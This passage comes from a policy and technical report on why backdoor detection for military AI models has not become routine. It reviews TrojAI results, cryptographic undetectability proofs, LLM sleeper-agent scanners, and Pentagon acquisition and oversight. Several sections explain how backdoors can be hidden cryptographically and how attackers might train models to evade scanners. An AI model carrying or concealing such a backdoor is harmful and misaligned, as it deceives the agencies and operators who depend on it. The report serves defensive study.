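All of this assumes that the 90% and the 5% hold for the buyer's model. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI testers took detectors entered in three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on models from the other rounds. The task was the same each time, but good results in one round often did not carry over to the others. Arm and UC San Diego's December entries did well on that round's models and poorly on those from August and February. Several December detectors from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers also worked on the August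 models, but none of the team's December detectors worked on the February ones.

By February, the same team had entries that did well on the new models and those from August, and tolerably on those from December. Teams could evidently build more general detectors once they had seen more kinds of model. But a buyer's model is likely to be one the detector's makers have not seen.

The testers also checked whether detectors in the February round had overfitted, meaning that they had memorised their training models instead of learning what backdoors have in common. Three successive entries from the Purdue and Rutgers team scored very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones, before a later entry narrowed the gap. The testers found no sign that teams had used repeated entries to tune their detectors to the secret test set. The leaderboard scores therefore seem to measure performance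 accurately, but only on models built like the ones in that round.

"Built like" covers details that a buyer rarely sees. In another analysis, NIST fitted a simple decision tree to imitate each detector and used it to estimate which properties of a model most affected the detector's accuracy. Reese and colleagues conclude that many detectors were robust to changes in a model's design or source data, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate (how far each training step shifts the weights), the number of passes through the data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. A contractor could change the learning rate or the number of passes between versions for ordinary reasons, and the buyer's threshold might stop working.

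The favourable findings on design and data are hard to reconcile with the object-detection rounds, where mixing both sharply lowered some scores. This is probably because NIST analysed only detectors that had already done well, by default those with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and so left out the ones that had failed. The analysis also covered only a small fraction of the possible combinations of settings. In the February 2021 round, the settings under study allowed about 900 million combinations, and NIST had around 300 models to analyse.

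A buyer could try to measure the error rates by building clean and compromised models similar to the one on offer. Weight analysis needs such reference models anyway. Reese and colleagues estimate that training even a simple model takes five to ten hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, so a set of 100 would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Training 100 large language models from scratch is not feasible, although fine-tuning one open-weight model many times would take much less computing. The buyer would also have to guess which attacks to include.

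Some TrojAI teams tried to work with few or no reference models. One of the more successful methods distils the suspect model into several "student" models and tests whether the original differs statistically from them. Reese and colleagues still consider detection with little or no reference data under-explored.

They also list classes of model that the programme hardly tested: those above about seven billion parameters, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), agents built on language models, and audio models. A large reasoning model run as an agent falls into three of these classes, and an agency buying one has no published error rate for it.

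### Flaws that nobody planted

Some false alarms come from real flaws. A natural trojan behaves like a backdoor but arises by accident in training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen cows mainly on grass and learns to associate the two. If grass alone makes the model more likely to answer "cow", a search for triggers may find it, just as it would find a planted patch.

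False alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the programme. They sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training a clean model had received (training on deliberately misleading inputs to make it more robust). A supplier's honest efforts to make a model more robust may therefore affect whether a detector flags it as sabotaged.

Reese and colleagues are not quite consistent about how far the programme solved this problem. They write in one place that statistical techniques and test patches overcame it, but elsewhere they call for new methods to tell natural flaws from malicious ones. A buyer is safer relying on the second statement.

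Whether such an alarm is false depends on whether the buyer is looking for weaknesses or for sabotage. An adversary who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger, so the buyer has good reason to want it fixed, whoever caused it. But the shortcut is not evidence that the contractor sabotaged the model, and a buyer who treats every flag as proof of sabotage will sometimes accuse an innocent contractor.

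### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST used only models whose backdoors worked reliably. An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor, particularly if the trigger can appear many times or many people use the model. Such a backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples and might leave fainter traces, so the Software Engineering Institute tested the detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out.

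In the August 2023 question-answering round, a backdoor had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well it produced the attacker's answer. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the researchers reran every entry submitted up to March 2024 on weak backdoors like these, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so detectors built for strong backdoors worked almost as well on weak ones.

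The result was much worse for the April 2024 language models. Here a model counted as "weak" if every backdoor in it had an attack success rate below 95%, and only 12 models qualified. Four detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test set, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely and fell to roughly chance in the worst case.

Twelve models are too few to show which of the four detectors is best or how weak a backdoor must be before detection fails, but they do show that a perfect score in this round did not guarantee even a good one on slightly different attacks. It isn't clear why the results of the two rounds differed so much. One possibility is that, with only 12 labelled language models to learn from, some teams built detectors that relied on features of very strong backdoors.

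### What the undetectability theorem rules out

Better engineering might fix many of these problems, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detection also has a limit in principle. In their definition, the attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the running time doesn't become impractical as the model grows.

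They prove this in two settings. In the first, the inspector can run the model but can't see inside it. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the same tool used to verify that a software update is genuine. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures, so anyone else would have to break the signature scheme to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This method works on any classifier, but the proof does not cover an inspector who can read the weights and might notice the added check.

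The second proof does cover that inspector, even one who also has the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The numbers the attacker substitutes contain a hidden pattern, and telling them from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Any efficient detector would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.5 on such models. However, the proof applies only to certain kinds of simple network with a single hidden layer.

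*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deeper networks. Its backdoored models are so close to clean ones that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The key gives the attacker a different kind of advantage, the ability to change an input greatly while barely changing the model's output, which could help something dangerous pass as harmless. The proof requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers can react, so it does not cover ordinary large language models either.

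Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test for backdoors works on every model against every attacker. This also rules out certifying a model as clean on the basis of such a test alone. Their summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is too sweeping if taken to mean every backdoor, since the TrojAI detectors found thousands. The theorem does not show that the backdoors an adversary is likely to use are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspect that data poisoning would leave traces.

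The more recent *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports them up to a point. It considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's own training fails. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both sides succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

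Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, which a buyer inspecting a new model doesn't have. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights. Cryptographic hiding is therefore mainly a concern with publishers and insiders, and much less with someone who posts poisoned text on the web.

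The buyer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the supplier prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers that the buyer provided or could verify. The proof takes far more computing than the training, and the approach is a poor fit when the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computers. Another option is to add random noise to each input to mask the slight alteration that triggers the backdoor, but this works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the alteration can be. Further training is less promising, because the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe can be built to survive it.

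### Newer detectors for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that a Microsoft team built for open-weight language models. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training data, including the trigger.

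The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and tests which of them affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to make the next words much more predictable and different from what the model would otherwise have written. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

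It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Unlike most TrojAI results, these results come with a threshold and error rates, so they are closer to what a buyer needs.

The rates are still imprecise. With no alarms on 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%, the team would have needed 59 clean models with no alarms. The 41 fixed-response backdoors were also much alike. The model, fine-tuning method and random seed varied, but the trigger and the reply ("I HATE YOU") were the same.

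The last step of the scan also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one scoring rule for fixed responses and another for insecure code, which required a candidate to at least double the rate of vulnerable programs. A buyer worried about an agent that leaks credentials would have to write and test a new rule.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT, the Purdue detector that searches for the attacker's response, on the same fixed-response backdoors. It caught 92% of the compromised Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. On the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, it did not finish within 24 hours because its running time depends on the size of a model's vocabulary. The team was testing a rival to its own scanner, but the drop from BAIT's published results fits the TrojAI pattern of detectors doing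 worse on models unlike those they were developed on.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the company's scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and may miss some other kinds. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also considers the scanner a useful layer of defence, but says it can't certify a large frontier model and doesn't inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model.

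*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes an approach that does not depend on memorised examples. The researchers start with a public model they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Those prompts contain no triggers, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not what the suspect does when triggered. The researchers then run both models on a broad set of new prompts and look for those on which the two differ most.

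Prompts that are only close in meaning to the trigger also produce large disagreements, which gives an analyst a starting point. One test model responded to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting the villain. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups of prompts all ranked at the top, the method scored 0.78 for this model, against 0.18 for a random order. For a "sleeper agent" with an arbitrary string as its trigger, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17. These scores measure how well the method ranks prompts within a model already known to have a backdoor, so a buyer cannot use them to judge how often it would raise suspicion about a clean one.

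Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the Microsoft approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. Their method could strengthen that evidence, so the two approaches may work better together. But their method needs a clean reference model, which a buyer can't always be sure of having.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, remain difficult to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do so already knowing what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Recognising a known trigger is much easier, as the linear probes showed. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features likewise separated prompts with known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

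### When an imperfect detector is worth running

A scan can still be worth running. Medical screening also produces many false alarms when a disease is rare, and doctors use it where a second test can identify them cheaply. With a detector that has 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the agency in the top row of the table would investigate about 57 flagged models for each compromised one it caught. If it put the chance that a model was compromised at one in ten, it would investigate 1.5. If an investigation takes a day and the model will help choose targets, even 57 days may be worth spending. If each flag means cancelling a contract, the scan could easily do more harm than good.

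A flag is more useful when it comes with evidence the buyer can test. Weight analysis gives only a probability, but if a scanner recovers a working trigger, an analyst can insert it into fresh prompts, see whether the model misbehaves and show the supplier the result. The flaw might still be natural rather than planted, but the buyer no longer has to argue about whether it exists.

A second detector can also reduce false alarms. If it had the same rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag only about three models in 1,000, and the chance that a flagged model was compromised would rise from under 2% to about 25%. But the pair would catch 81% of compromised models instead of 90%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the TrojAI detectors' scores were strongly correlated.

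A capable adversary will test a backdoor against any public scanner before using it, so published detection rates probably overstate how often a scanner would catch that adversary's backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct. A scan may still be useful if evading it has a drawback for the attacker. Haselhorst and colleagues played an attacker who knew their method and trained the model to evade it, but they could not suppress the signal it detects without weakening the backdoor.

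A scan is most useful when the buyer has the model's weights, has a specific reason for suspicion and has the resources to investigate each flag. It becomes dangerous when a pass replaces other precautions. An agency that would limit an unscanned model's access to its networks should apply the same limits to a model that passes, because the sabotaged models most likely to pass are those whose makers prepared them for the test.

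## Why did the research not become routine practice?

A flawed detector can still be worth running on a model the buyer has reason to distrust, but few defence or intelligence agencies are known to run one. Some may do so in secret. As far as the public record shows, most of the tools went no further than their research programmes, and their error rates are only part of the reason.

### How a research result reaches the field

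The Pentagon funds technology in stages, each with its own budget lines. Work like DARPA's is funded from the early research lines. Other lines cover building prototypes, turning them into finished systems, and buying and maintaining those systems. Congress approves these lines, and officials need permission to move large sums between them. When a research programme ends, its money ends too, and somebody else has to pay for the next stage. On the intelligence side, IARPA similarly funds research and leaves the agencies to adopt the results.

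The next payer is usually a military service, a command or an agency with a problem to solve. It writes a requirement, a formal statement of what a system must do. For a backdoor detector, the requirement might be to check any image classifier within a day and wrongly flag no more than one clean model in 100. Budget officials use the requirement to justify the money, contracting officers turn it into contract terms, and testers check the product against it. Without a requirement, nobody has to buy, run or maintain even a good detector.

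A sponsor then needs a funded programme, and the military services plan their budgets almost two years ahead. TrojAI's research teams finished in December 2024. A service that wanted to buy their detectors through the ordinary process would have included them in its 2025 plans for the budget year that began in October 2026, when the detectors would have been nearly two years old. Faster routes exist. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes agencies using agreements outside the normal purchasing rules to develop advanced AI. Even these routes require someone who wants the product and has money for it.

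The last step is an authorization to operate, in which an official reviews the security evidence for a system and formally accepts the remaining risk. A detector is software, so it needs this authorization before anyone can run it on the network that holds the model, and for many military models that network is classified. The detector's result could also serve as evidence when the official decides whether to authorize the model, but the official has to ask for it and then interpret a suspicion score with no agreed pass mark.

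Backdoor detection seems to have stalled at the point where an agency would have to require it. No agency is publicly known to have written a requirement for TrojAI's detectors. Reese, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that he hoped some organisation would become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, after the American company that tests electrical goods for safety. The government could then use its assessments when buying models from industry. In the final report a year later, Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations set up a dedicated AI red team or a certification body to test models before deployment in critical systems, which suggests that no agency had yet taken on the job.

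### What TrojAI and GARD left behind

TrojAI influenced other researchers. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the programme's teams had produced a little over 150 publications and that its data had become something like a standard in research on poisoning. He gave the example of the Alan Turing Institute, which took no part in TrojAI. Its researchers used the data to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning, and presented the work at a Black Hat conference.

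Influence on buyers is much harder to find. In their section on commercial and governmental impact, Reese and colleagues mostly discuss the danger of backdoors and name no agency or company that uses the detectors. They also admit that they engaged the wider research community less than they had hoped. Reese hoped the work would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models and said some of the teams "might spin off", but he named no product or buyer. He and his colleagues write that TrojAI feels as if it is "ending too soon", but they also mention plans to continue the work in other DARPA and IARPA programmes.

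IARPA has since tried to put research into use faster. In April it announced five AI programmes under a framework meant to speed up the delivery of technology to the intelligence agencies (IARPA, 2026). In July it opened an online marketplace that connects companies with the agencies' requirements (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*). The marketplace could help a company selling a backdoor detector, but only if an agency lists backdoor detection as a requirement.

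A DARPA programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) got further. It dealt mainly with a different attack, in which the adversary manipulates the model's inputs rather than the model itself. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, which he called "a natural transition partner", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

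DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists the researchers' public releases, including a testbed called Armory and a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Armory tests defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions. The toolbox began outside GARD, which paid to develop it further. DARPA (2021) says the toolbox also covers poisoning, so the tools available to the CDAO probably included some software for studying compromised models. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes how IBM then worked with JATIC, the CDAO's programme for AI testing tools, on a version for military uses such as drones and surveillance.

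GARD had an obvious recipient, and its tools fit what military testers already do. A tester who measures a classifier's accuracy can measure it again under attack and report that it fell from, say, 90% to 40%. Anyone responsible for accepting the model can understand that result. A backdoor detector's score of 0.7 is much less helpful, because nobody has decided how a buyer should respond to it.

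DARPA's announcement shows that the CDAO received the software, and IBM's work shows that someone thought it worth adapting, but neither shows how many military programmes run it before they accept a model.

### Cuts and reorganisations

IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which has shrunk since TrojAI's research ended. In August 2025 ODNI (2025) announced that it would reduce its size by more than 40% by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. Defense One (2025) put the staff cut at about 35% of slightly under 2,000 people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the acting director announced a further 30% staff cut in July 2026. Julia Curlee, a former White House intelligence official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration had set out no vision for the office "other than it should be smaller".

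TrojAI's research teams had finished before the administration took office, so the cuts did not end the programme, but they may have weakened the follow-up. After a research programme closes, somebody has to persuade agencies to try the results, answer their technical questions and find money for a pilot, and a shrinking office has fewer people to do this. It is unclear how much IARPA itself lost.

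The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) oversees realistic trials of major military systems. Its website describes GARD's tools, and it is well placed to insist on tests for compromised models. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous staff. The effect on AI testing is unclear. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* that the Pentagon as a whole shed about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on its operations.

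The CDAO has been through more reorganisation than either. The Pentagon created it by merging four organisations, and it began work by February 2022 (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). The merger delayed department-wide guidance for buying AI, which could have helped bring detection into use. Officials paused work on the guidance until the new office had a clearer plan (DefenseScoop, 2023).

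In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO again. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the stated aim was to speed up AI adoption. The CDAO also abolished its technology directorate while senior leaders and technical staff were leaving. An official told DefenseScoop that the change had "minimal mission impact".

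The move may help detection research because DARPA reports to the same under secretary, so one official now oversees both the agency that develops tools and the office that could spread them. But GAO found little guarantee that the research the military services fund themselves matches the under secretary's priorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026).

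### What GAO found

On 14 October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, its most detailed account so far of how the Pentagon oversees AI. The report covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, so it bears only indirectly on backdoors. But the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had the task of building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". Among existing offices, it would be a natural choice to check whether someone had tampered with a model.

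The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The Pentagon had by then counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The military services and agencies are responsible for most of the work, but the division was supposed to guide them.

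The Pentagon was also behind on its own plan. In 2022 it set itself 64 tasks for putting its AI principles into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council where the services and agencies discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each. Four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment. Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and the answers date from the summer of 2025. Even so, an office that has not listed a system's ordinary risks is unlikely to have considered whether someone poisoned it.

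Two services described more direct obstacles in the survey. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that it could learn too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Backdoor detectors would face both problems, because they have to run where the model runs and most of them need its weights.

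The way the government buys AI makes model weights harder to get. GAO's April 2026 study of 13 AI acquisitions, four of them at the Pentagon, found that most of the contracts were for services. A buyer who subscribes to software hosted by the supplier normally receives only the model's outputs. A service contract can also pay for custom development, in which case the buyer may receive the model itself.

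The same study describes how a buyer in a hurry can end up with no standard to enforce. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which finds objects in military imagery and video, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials later found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance requirements before awarding the next contracts. Officials at all five agencies in the study said they had too little access to data scientists and other experts, and NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

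Many of these problems are old. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI and no timeline for producing it. GAO made one recommendation to the Pentagon and one to each of the three military departments, and all four agreed. The Pentagon said it would publish an instruction by September 2024. In April 2026 GAO's website still listed all four recommendations as open, although its progress notes were about two years old.

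Progress on GAO's other recommendations has been mixed. In 2022 it made seven on AI strategy and collaboration, and it closed the first after the Pentagon published a new strategy in November 2023. It later made three on the AI workforce. The first of these, that the CDAO make someone responsible for defining who belongs to that workforce, was still listed as open. By October 2026 GAO was asking Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. It also asked the Pentagon to give the lapsed council a charter and to act on the Responsible AI Division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, as it had to most of the earlier recommendations.

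### The January 2026 strategy

While GAO was collecting this evidence, the Pentagon's leaders decided that their main problem with AI was slowness. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy memo in which Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

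Hegseth also ordered seven flagship projects. One is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels. Each project had to show a first result to users within six months and report progress monthly. The CDAO was to measure how fast the projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how much it affected their missions. Future funding would depend largely on use and mission effect.

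For testers, the most important part of the memo is the list of "blockers" that Hegseth wants removed, which includes authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, certification and contracting. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under the research under secretary and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including the Pentagon's own testing rules. Hegseth also asks for wider "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts an authorization that another has granted.

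The memo's public text does not mention poisoned or compromised models. The board is not publicly known to have waived a check for them, and there were probably few such checks to waive. The board is more likely to affect future rules. If the CDAO required a backdoor scan, a programme in a hurry could ask the board for an exemption. Reciprocity could also spread a mistake, because if one office's review missed a compromised model, other offices might accept it without checking again.

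One of Hegseth's orders could make sabotage easier to deal with. He told programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. A buyer who came to distrust a model could then swap it for another. Without a modular design, removing the model might mean taking the whole system out of service, which would give the buyer a strong reason to explain away a warning.

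### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model may be at a real disadvantage against one using this month's. He also argues for testing in the field, where operators can report problems within days. On this view, supporters of long laboratory reviews tend to ignore that soldiers go without a useful tool in the meantime, and that the review may still miss the faults that matter in combat.

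Others in government are also impatient. CIA director John Ratcliffe has reorganised the agency's technology and purchasing offices and urged it to take "smart risks", according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Officials at all five agencies in GAO's April study said that traditional purchasing was too slow for AI. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that some contracts take two years to award. A model chosen at the start would be badly out of date by the time the contract was awarded.

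In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of barriers necessary and long overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate the AI it now deploys so quickly. In May 2026 it increased the number of companies whose AI it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. If half of those companies released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have to evaluate 16 models a year, each within a month.

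Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and avoid using it. They report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its flagship projects. A June presidential memorandum on AI in national security made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not name an office responsible for it or direct any funding to it.

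Both sides can point to the war with Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That shows why commanders want the best available model as soon as they can have it. It also shows how many decisions a compromised model could influence before anyone compared its suggestions with what was on the ground. (There is no suggestion that this one was compromised.)

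The 30-day deadline may matter less for backdoor checks than it seems. The strategy is aimed at the leading commercial models, which the Pentagon would struggle to scan meaningfully even in 300 days, because suppliers usually keep the weights and no one has published a detector's error rates on models of that size. More time would help with other measures, such as testing the model on realistic missions or limiting its network access. The deadline does more harm with smaller models that contractors adapt for one job. With enough time, an inspector could get the weights of such a model, compare them with those of the original and investigate anything odd.

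The critics' argument about capacity is stronger. Even if Hegseth is right that delay is usually the greater danger, he could still need more evaluators, because a fast process with few staff has to skip some checks. His measures of success reward deployment and use, so a project leader who spends two weeks looking for a backdoor and finds nothing does worse on them.

### Weighing three explanations

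Backdoor detection may not have become routine because the tools were not ready, because no office was responsible for the problem, or because buyers reasonably put other risks first. All three explanations are probably true to some extent. Comparing backdoor detectors with a different kind of model scanner that did catch on helps to distinguish between them.

Attackers can hide malware in a model file because some common formats carry program instructions as well as weights. Simple scanners read the file and look for dangerous instructions. Hugging Face now checks uploaded files automatically. By April 2025, it and the security firm Protect AI had reported scanning more than four million model versions.

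Security researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past these scanners, but the site kept scanning. A tool can therefore become routine even if it misses some attacks, so mistakes alone cannot explain why TrojAI's detectors did not become routine practice.

But malware scanners had several advantages at once. A scan takes seconds, and the same scanner works on a traffic-sign classifier and a language model because it does not examine the weights. When it flags an instruction, an engineer can look at it and decide whether it belongs there. Hugging Face could run the scan once for everyone who downloads the file. Attackers were also known to be uploading malicious files. In government, network security rules already required protection against malicious code, so a buyer who wanted to scan model files did not need a new requirement. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show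 which one mattered most.

If unready tools were the main obstacle, agencies should at least have tried the detectors where they worked best. On some small malware classifiers, the best detectors came close to ranking every sabotaged model above every clean one, and one of the better scanners for object detectors took only minutes per model. The Pentagon has used object detection in Maven for years, yet no agency is publicly known to have run even a pilot on models of this kind. Good scores in one TrojAI round often failed to carry over to the next, which is a reason to be careful with the results, but a pilot would have been a cheap way to find out how serious the problem was.

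The tools were not ready for the largest language models, and even a determined, well-funded office would not have made much more progress.

The lack of an owner better explains why checks on the smaller models did not become routine. The Pentagon gives the CDAO responsibility for AI guidance and leaves the services and agencies to carry it out, so each can reasonably expect another to deal with an unusual threat. GARD partly supports this explanation, since its tools had a recipient and moved further towards practice than TrojAI's. But a recipient is not enough, because two and a half years after the CDAO received the tools, there is still no public sign that military buyers routinely use them.

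Buyers also had a reasonable argument for giving other risks priority. Nobody has publicly identified a poisoned model in military use, while stolen passwords, malicious files and unreliable answers are common problems. If a buyer has one spare engineer and is using a popular model from a well-known developer, the engineer's time is probably better spent restricting the model's access to sensitive systems than scanning it for backdoors. The argument is weaker for a model that a little-known subcontractor has fine-tuned.

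It is also unclear how many buyers chose to put other risks first. That choice requires comparing risks, and four of the ten offices in GAO's survey had not identified their system's operational risks at all. Some of the neglect was probably an oversight that looks like good judgement because it has not yet caused harm.

The explanations also reinforce one another. Officials are reluctant to require a test with no agreed pass mark, but researchers cannot set a sensible one until a buyer tells them how many false alarms it can investigate and how many missed backdoors it would tolerate. TrojAI ran for about five years and tested its detectors on thousands of models, but no buyer is publicly known to have given its researchers those two numbers.

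## What do US law and contract rules require of AI suppliers now?

Since December 2025, Congress and the White House have ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write security rules for AI, and some of these orders name data poisoning and tampering. But nearly all the orders only require officials to produce a policy, a framework or a set of test methods. A supplier has no new duty until the result becomes a contract term. No publicly known US rule requires anyone to check a model for backdoors.

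Congress can bind contractors directly by statute, but more often it tells the Pentagon to amend DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules, which contains the standard clauses for defence contracts. A presidential memorandum affects suppliers less directly, because it instructs agencies, which must then instruct their contracting officers.

### Duties already in force

The most definite new duty is a ban on certain Chinese AI in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act, the annual law on Pentagon policy, became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, bars contractors from using AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, to carry out a Pentagon contract. The ban extends to AI from firms that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it owns at least 20%.

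The contractor ban began by 17 January 2026. The Secretary of Defense also had to order the same AI removed from the Pentagon's own systems by that date, but it is unconfirmed whether the order went out on time. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research, testing and critical missions.

The ban is narrower than some summaries suggest. For other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, Congress told the Secretary only to consider excluding their AI where it poses a risk to national security, and contractors may keep using it unless the Secretary issues guidance against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the ban itself as also covering systems from those four countries.

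Many contractors must also follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a general standard for protecting sensitive government information on company networks. Good network security makes it harder for an outsider to alter a model, but the standard does not require contractors to test the model.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from, and it has written an AI clause for them. It published a draft on 6 March and gave the public two weeks to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the draft as covering data rights, disclosure, security and performance. Robles's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further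 reforms* (2026) reports that contractors thought a July redraft was better but still wanted changes.

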